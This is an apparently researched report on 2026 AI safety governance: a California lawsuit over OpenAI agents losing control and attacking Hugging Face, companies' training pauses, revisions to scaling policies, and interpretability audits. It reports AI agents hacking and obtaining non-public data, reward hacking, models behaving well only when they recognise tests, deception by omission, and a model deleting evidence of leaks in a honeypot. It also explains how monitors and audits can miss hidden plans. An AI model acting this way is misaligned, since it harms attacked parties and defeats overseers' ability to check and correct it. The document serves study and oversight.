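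According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported the incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, the month before the attack on Hugging Face.

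OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to deal with the problem. He cited the technical and independent reports on the attack and OpenAI's stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

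No court has ruled on the allegations. Anthropic's incidents support Pusateri's point that OpenAI was not alone, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI disregarded its own warnings. The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue is consistent with that charge, but it could also have been an honest misjudgement by people who did not yet know what the agents could do. Internal messages could help a court decide which it was by showing what the responders knew and whether company policy required them to stop the evaluation.

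The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits it made from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fine would be only $400,000. It might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements. But binding orders on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more than the fine to a company seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

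### The decisions of 2026 compared

The table gives costs in lost time, staff or sales, because the companies' accounts put no price on them.

| Decision | Trigger | Duration | Cost to the company | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undoes some training of Mythos Preview, February | Staff saw reward hacking | Three days of training discarded | The computing power used in those days | Fair: specific, but only Anthropic's account |
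| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments, April | Staff could not check environments fast enough | About a month | Staff time and slower changes to training | Fair: Anthropic's account, which admits errors |
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic's assessment of its hacking ability | A newer model with safeguards reached the public in June | Lost sales | Good for the restriction, weaker for the danger |
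| OpenAI suspends internal use of a long-horizon model | Employees saw failures while using it | Until new tests and monitoring were ready | Employees lost the use of the model | Fair: only OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for models it plans to release | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Delay to parts of Astra | Good for the pause and its trigger |
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Until 28 August | Delay to future versions of Astra | Good for the hold, unclear which trigger mattered more |
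| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | OpenAI's disclosure, then Anthropic's own incidents | Several weeks, longer for some | Slower training | Good: Anthropic admits that the prompt came from outside |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's cybersecurity functions, September | OpenAI's capability tests | From launch, with wider access to follow | Fewer customers for those functions and some interrupted work | Good for the restriction, weaker for Astra's safety |
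| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models, September | A research model gained internet access | 11 days | No frontier training or internal use | Good for the dates, weaker for how well the repairs worked |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's alignment tests | Permanent; GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November | A missed October launch | Good: a named official gave specific reasons |

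## How far have scaling policies bound the companies that adopted them?

When OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was applying a rule, written before the model existed, that a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity needs stronger safeguards. Scaling policies are meant to get a company to decide what counts as too dangerous before it has spent heavily on a model and promised it to customers. Since 2023 these policies have led companies to test for specific dangers and build safeguards against them. But companies write their own policies and can change them, and several loosened theirs as their models approached the thresholds.

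### From a dangerous ability to a required safeguard

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic, for example, first named dangerous abilities. One threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. The baseline was what the same people could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given enough money and up to a year.

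The company then had to decide when a model needed a full assessment. One trigger was six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training. Another was a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Doubling both computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms would be enough.

In the full assessment, testers mapped the ways an attacker could use the model and tried to draw out its dangerous abilities, using a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic required itself to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had reached it.

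If a model reached the weapons threshold, Anthropic had to apply a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The safeguards on customers' use of the model had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. The security standard covered most attackers, including criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not states that specifically targeted Anthropic.

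If Anthropic could not meet these standards at once, it could use quicker measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking some answers. If those were inadequate, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. The policy also said that if a model still in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Once that standard was in place, training could resume even if the safeguards against misuse were not ready.

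### How the idea spread

The idea of scaling policies came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the organisation introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, followed that September. Anthropic has credited METR's framework, but versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its policy do not list individual authors, so it is hard to tell how much any one safety researcher contributed. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

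OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came next. Anthropic says both companies adopted broadly similar rules within a few months of its own announcement. It counts this as a success for its policy, which it had hoped would start a "race to the top" in which competitors copied one another's safeguards. The timing fits that account, but METR had put its proposal to the whole industry, so the two companies may have been following METR as much as they were following Anthropic.

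At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so. METR found that nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. The policies cover different dangers. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misaligned models. The policy of Cohere, a smaller developer, mostly covers more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination.

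### The first expensive safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It added the safeguards as a precaution when its tests could not establish how dangerous a model was. In its 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic writes that its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

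If the policy had required Anthropic to prove that a model was dangerous before restricting it, the company could have released the model on the same evidence without the extra safeguards.

To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon. It also needed ways to find and fix jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and to vet the trusted users it exempted from some restrictions. Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. It later called the overall costs "reasonable" without giving a sum.

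Anthropic says its scaling policy led it to build better classifiers. It had a reason to praise the old policy, since it was defending a new version, but it admitted in the same document that other parts of its plan had failed.

In July 2025, OpenAI gave a High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. The rating meant that ChatGPT agent needed robust safeguards before its release. METR quotes an earlier finding by OpenAI's testers that deep research, the company's research tool, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats when tested without safeguards.

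Both companies had to add safeguards but could still launch. The policies would face a harder test if a company reached a threshold and could not build the required safeguards in time.

### Narrower standards and softer wording

Anthropic began adjusting its policy well before Opus 4. The first version required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards but would no longer automatically require them. Anthropic no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. It also doubled the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each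 new safety level before building models at the level below. These reasons are sensible, but each change also gave the company more freedom.

The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to judge because Anthropic made it in the same month it had to meet the standard. Previously, the only insider threats it had explicitly excluded from the ASL-3 security standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer had to stop the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

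Anthropic argued that the danger in biology came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model. However, a single employee who put the weights online could give everyone an unguarded model, so the argument depends on such thefts being very unlikely. The timing of the change gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious, but it does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the older standard.

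OpenAI and Anthropic both made their rules depend partly on their competitors. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy already had a similar exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest in persuading the US government to act.

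Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same development at Google DeepMind. Version 3.0 of its framework, unlike the previous version, lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to that of competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Google DeepMind also made a threshold for AI research less precise. It had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but now refers only to "historical rates".

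Rules like these worry critics because each company can truthfully argue that its own contribution to the risk is small, even when the combined risk is large. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. A company that stops alone removes at most one of the five points, and less if its customers move to a competitor. If all five continue for that reason, the total stays at five. Stelling and colleagues also point out that when one company lowers its standards, it lowers the baseline by which the others judge themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has defended flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

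xAI loosened its policy most clearly. In February 2025 it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. It had also removed specific capability thresholds that appeared in its draft. Grok 4, which it released in July, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a report similar to a system card, despite having promised to share its test results. They caution that a company can change its published wording without changing its practice, but xAI and Google DeepMind did not give clear reasons for their changes, which would have helped outsiders tell whether their practices had changed too.

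### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

GovAI explains that Anthropic's scaling policy, from its first version, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

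| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General commitment | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out its own safety plans, publish its assessment of the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them |
| Required security is missing during training | Pause until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay only for "highly capable" models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close competitors have strong safety measures |
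| Safeguards on a released model are inadequate | Use equivalent interim measures or withdraw the model | No automatic withdrawal; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk is acceptable |
| A model could help experts create new kinds of biological weapon | Probably ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet specified | At least ASL-3 protections, applied to more uses; stronger ones are a recommendation to the industry |
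| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development and outside review; comparable security is a recommendation |
| A competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its requirements | Anthropic may rely on this in deciding to go ahead, if the board and the Trust approve |

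The remaining promises to delay apply only to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018–2024, into one. This definition resembles the highest research threshold in version 2.2, where Anthropic estimated that computing power for frontier training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year, so two years' progress in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

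If Anthropic has trained such a model and a competitor with weak safeguards is three months behind, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and its competitor does not have strong safety measures. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause training if it lacked the required security, unless it used the exception in the footnote. Even when Anthropic does have a clear lead, its promise lasts only as long as it believes it has one.

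#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that a company that stops development alone may make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case. Governments had also moved slowly and were putting competitiveness and economic growth first. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the protection Anthropic had envisaged for later levels. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security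 for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Dropping the pledge openly was more honest than keeping it in name only. The argument about security is also convincing, since no company can promise protection that nobody knows how to build. But a company can stop training a model without help from a government or a competitor, so whether Anthropic should have kept its pledge depends mostly on whether stopping alone would do more harm than good.

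In place of the pledge, Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It grades its own progress on the roadmap and calls the goals public but not binding. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has withheld significant information from the public version. The reviewers may publish their disagreements as long as they do not reveal confidential information. This gives outsiders more to examine, but a critical review would not oblige Anthropic to stop.

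Anthropic has continued to revise its scaling policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fourth update in less than five months.

### Did safety staff lose the argument?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued for the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The footnote in version 2.2 supports him, at least for that version.

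Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky encouraged companies to adopt scaling policies and wrote the report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now regards the strategy of specific commitments as a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which does not make his argument wrong but does mean he is not a disinterested expert.

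Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as much firmer than a plan. One recalled, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that in almost every conversation about the policy, employees had called it an explicit commitment and said he should hold the company accountable. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been consistent. Another commenter disagreed, citing the report on if-then commitments.

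Zvi treated the change as a question of trust and pointed out that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand, a fair question for someone claiming a successful prediction. Other critics objected that Anthropic was treating competitive pressure as fixed when it could do more to change it, above all by pressing for regulation.

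Karnofsky's warning about the small print answers the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it is a weaker answer to people who relied on what employees told them. A promise to stop is most valuable when the people who made it think stopping is unwise, because that is when they will be tempted to go on. If they can cancel it whenever they believe going on is better, outsiders have to trust their judgement, just as they would without the promise.

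Karnofsky seems to have changed his mind rather than been overruled, since a safety researcher whom executives had overruled would have been arguing to keep the pledge. Some of his colleagues who had told outsiders to rely on the policy may still have opposed the rewrite and lost. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that stopping alone would not help because competitors would carry on, not that powerful models have turned out to be harmless. Competition could therefore have changed the policy without any executive overruling anyone.

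### Grading the companies

One group of researchers examined how firm the promises in the companies' safety frameworks were, and another looked for public evidence that companies had kept earlier promises to the White House.

Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving lower marks for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm commitments. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

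Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't come only from asking for things that no AI company does.

Among the companies rated, only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for managing risk. OpenAI scored 90% for having a committee that advises its leaders on safety, but only 50% for the committee's ability to challenge them, because the leaders can make decisions without the committee. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their reports without interference. Measures against losing control of a model were especially weak, with a median score of 6%.

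These grades describe companies' documents, and a company may do more than it has published or less than it has promised. The researchers did not judge whether the promised procedures would work well. They acknowledge that their scores involve judgement and have published their reasoning for each one. SaferAI also helped write the third-placed framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, so it includes credit for rules that the company has since dropped.

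In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that sixteen companies had kept eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting on models' limitations. The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people independently scored each company and agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the whole group discussed the rest.

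The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The table gives the results of both studies for companies that appear in at least one. The two columns measure different things, so percentages are comparable only within a column.

| Company | Strength of its safety framework | Public evidence of keeping its White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
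| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | Not a signatory |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

Wang and colleagues report that eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights and that none scored above two-thirds. They give the average as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, because with those scores the average cannot exceed about 21%.

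The companies had also promised to empower their trust and safety teams. The researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and found enough evidence of one only at Google and Inflection. OpenAI did not earn this point, although it had the highest total score. It had disbanded its Superalignment team that same year, after giving it far less computing power than many readers of its public promise had expected.

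A low score in this study may mean only that a company published little, since most of the commitments did not require public proof. Security is especially hard to score, because a company that reveals every detail of its defences may help an attacker. Some high scores are also misleading, because companies that made no audio or image models still received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether companies would have done the same things without the commitments.

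Neither study tested whether a company would follow its scaling policy when doing so was expensive. Testing that would take records of what the company's testers found, what the policy required and what executives then did.

Legislators have begun to give the policies some legal force. GovAI writes that the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation, though it is unclear what would count as one. That would be a small sum for the richest AI companies, but a breach could also lead to an investigation and damaging publicity. Anthropic covers these legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it is uncertain whether California could fine the company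 for breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

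## What have interpretability programs changed?

Scaling policies depend mostly on tests of how a model behaves, which can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Interpretability researchers look for signs of this recognition in the model's internal computations, which the company can examine even when the model writes nothing about them. Their work has changed how Anthropic audits its models before release and how it investigates incidents. Public cases in which their findings delayed a release or stopped a training run are much harder to find.

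### Splitting a model's activity into features

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers first hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one concept, but most neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated ones. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* explains this by "superposition", in which a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons because each concept is a combination of neurons.

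Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". If the three neurons fire at strengths of 2, 1 and 1, the model is representing a cat and a chair but no bread, because those strengths are the sum of "cat" (1, 1, 0) and "chair" (1, 0, 1). In a real model, nobody knows the combinations in advance, and there are so many concepts that the same strengths can be split up in many ways.

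A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns how to split them. Its first half converts the activations into a much longer list of "feature" strengths, most of them zero. Its second half tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training reduces the sum of two penalties:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

The first penalty discourages the autoencoder from losing information. The second pushes it to represent each set of activations with only a few features, and the number λ controls how hard it pushes. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would give "cat" and "chair" a strength of 1 and "bread" a strength of 0.

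Researchers label each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and working out what they have in common, or they have another AI model do this. They can also change a feature's strength and see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the altered model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such experiments are better evidence of what a feature does than its label is, because a feature can be active during a behaviour without causing it.

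### Chris Olah and the team at Anthropic

Chris Olah was one of the first researchers to try to explain systematically how neural networks work internally. He began at Google, continued at OpenAI, and then left with Amodei and others to found Anthropic. The field's early work was on image models, where researchers found, for example, a neuron that detected cars partly from the wheels underneath. At Anthropic, Olah and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021. Amodei writes that the founders made interpretability central to the company's direction. Olah had started this research before Anthropic existed, so the programme probably owes more to him than to any commercial plan.

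The team applied sparse autoencoders to a small model in October 2023 and to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in May 2024, finding more than 30 million features in the latter. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the team had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members in June 2024 and was hiring at least seven more, according to *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). OpenAI had disbanded its similarly sized Superalignment team a month earlier. Anthropic's team had begun with data that fitted on a single GPU, but was using 100 terabytes by the October 2023 paper. Shuffling that data, so that the autoencoder would not learn patterns from its order, took days until engineers redesigned the process. These details show that the work had become expensive, but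 Anthropic's post gives no figure for the team's share of the company's compute.

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He also said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a model's decisions. Some of the team's growth may therefore reflect expected sales as well as concern about safety.

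### Searching for a planted problem

To test whether these methods were useful in practice, Anthropic had a "red team" deliberately give a model an alignment problem (Amodei's example is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task). Several "blue teams" then tried to find the problem. Amodei reports that "multiple blue teams succeeded" and that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools.

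The exercise had a known answer, so Anthropic could check whether the auditors were right, which it usually cannot do when auditing a new model. But Amodei does not say how many teams took part, what access each had to the model and its training data, or how many failed. A successful team might have found the problem mainly by reading the training data or talking to the model. His account is evidence that interpretability can help an audit, but it doesn't show that the auditors needed it.

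*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which Anthropic researchers published in May 2026, provides better evidence on that point. Their method uses two copies of a model. One describes a set of activations in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards them for an accurate reconstruction, so the first copy has to put useful information into its text. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

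They also tested the tool on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Still, a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to detect than one that develops by accident over a long training run.

### Does a model behave well only because it recognises a test?

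Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what it calls an initial effort to audit a frontier model through its internal representations. Researchers compared the finished model with an early version from the same training run and looked for features that had become more active in alignment tests. These included features for "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". During training, the model had apparently become better at recognising artificial situations.

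The researchers then suppressed such representations to see whether the model's good behaviour depended on them. They did this with ten features and four other patterns of activation. They computed one of these patterns by giving the model a statement that it was being tested and another that it was in an ordinary conversation, then subtracting the activations for the second from those for the first.

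They used three sets of tests. One consisted of "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems unlikely to be caught.

| Test | How often the model wrote that it might be a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9%, depending on what was suppressed |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few per cent at most |
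| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that had been leaking a company's techniques and could delete the evidence without leaving a record. The model normally refused. When the researchers suppressed one of the test-related patterns, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model writes nothing about it.

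Suppressing features might have disrupted the model, so the researchers also suppressed ten features chosen at random and saw no misaligned actions. That makes general disruption a less likely explanation, but the original features could have represented ethics as well as tests, or suppressing them could have weakened the model's reasoning. The card also points out that the model was not necessarily hiding bad intentions, since recognising a test might just remind it of its principles.

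The results were fairly reassuring about Sonnet 4.5. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests without any suppression. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also stresses that the findings don't suggest the model was secretly misaligned. But Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 on the original honeypots had made it look safer than it was, and Anthropic would have had a harder time discovering this without the interpretability work.

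Anthropic has kept using such methods. Another of its system cards includes a further suppression experiment and a section on monitoring features for signs of "deception by omission", added after a model had left out worrying information about the company. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used a tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

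#### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced another way of looking for unspoken reasoning, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises for general readers. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations there affects the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J. The lens then converts any activations at that layer into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary (leaving out some rescaling):

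token scores = output matrix × J × activations

The output matrix normally turns the model's final activations into predictions of the next token. Tokens with high scores are those the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from what happens to follow in one context.

In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that did not appear in the model's answers. It also sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. The researchers also applied the lens to two models they knew to be misaligned. It showed "reward" and "bias" in one trained to please a biased grader, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code.

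The lens is easier to read than millions of numbered features, but in its basic form it can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the paper says it captures the model's underlying structure only approximately. An auditor who sees no suspicious words therefore can't conclude that the model has no suspicious plans.

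### Google DeepMind's comparison with a simpler method

While Anthropic was expanding its programme, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was having doubts about sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model, so researchers can't easily tell whether an autoencoder has found them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues decided to test autoencoders on a practical task instead. If the features autoencoders found were as informative as researchers hoped, they should outperform simpler methods at something.

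The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's smaller models, including requests disguised by a jailbreak. The simpler method, a linear probe, scores each request with a weighted sum of the model's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 1,014 similar ones and 3,850 from other sources, some with new jailbreaks. The researchers expected the probe to do well on familiar examples but thought the autoencoder might do better on new ones, because a detector using a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

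Each detector's score was the probability that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training examples and the similar ones, and at least 0.999 on the new ones.

The autoencoder did worse. No single feature could properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, and it worked on similar examples, but it did clearly worse on new kinds of examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

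The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. On new examples, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with the further training. A loss of 0.048 means the probe ranks about one more pair in 20 in the wrong order. The autoencoder evidently lost some information needed for the task.

This comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the team had used it to clean the data. Through a feature for question marks, they found that only the harmless examples contained questions. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to treat questions as harmless and done worse on new examples. The researchers thought they could have found the problem in other ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results from simple methods for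 finding flaws in data.

Smith and colleagues stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They kept the method as a tool and said others should keep studying it, but thought the field had invested too much in it. Their own experiment alone would not have changed their minds, but other groups had also reported disappointing results. The team planned to study how training changes a model, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering. They also saw linear probes as a way to monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour that takes little compute.

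In this case, safety researchers clearly changed their company's research methods, by testing their own favoured technique, sparse autoencoders, against a strong alternative. Later work has mostly supported their doubts about the technique. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial problem in which they knew all the true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams got different features from the same model.

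The original reason for using autoencoders is also in dispute. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the interpretability company that has since agreed to examine OpenAI's models, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. In a preliminary study of an open model, he estimated that roughly 90% of the units he examined had one main function. If he is right, researchers could study many neurons directly. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the work important but warns that the figure can't be compared directly with earlier, much lower estimates. He also quotes an observer who found interpretability researchers much less excited about the work than OpenAI employees from outside the field.

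### Have the findings changed any decisions?

Anthropic mostly cites evidence other than interpretability when it explains its decisions. It released Sonnet 4.5 with ASL-3 safeguards after the model outperformed earlier ones on automated tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the same rating. Anthropic and OpenAI also pointed to what models had done, in tests or in real systems, to explain the pauses and restrictions of 2026.

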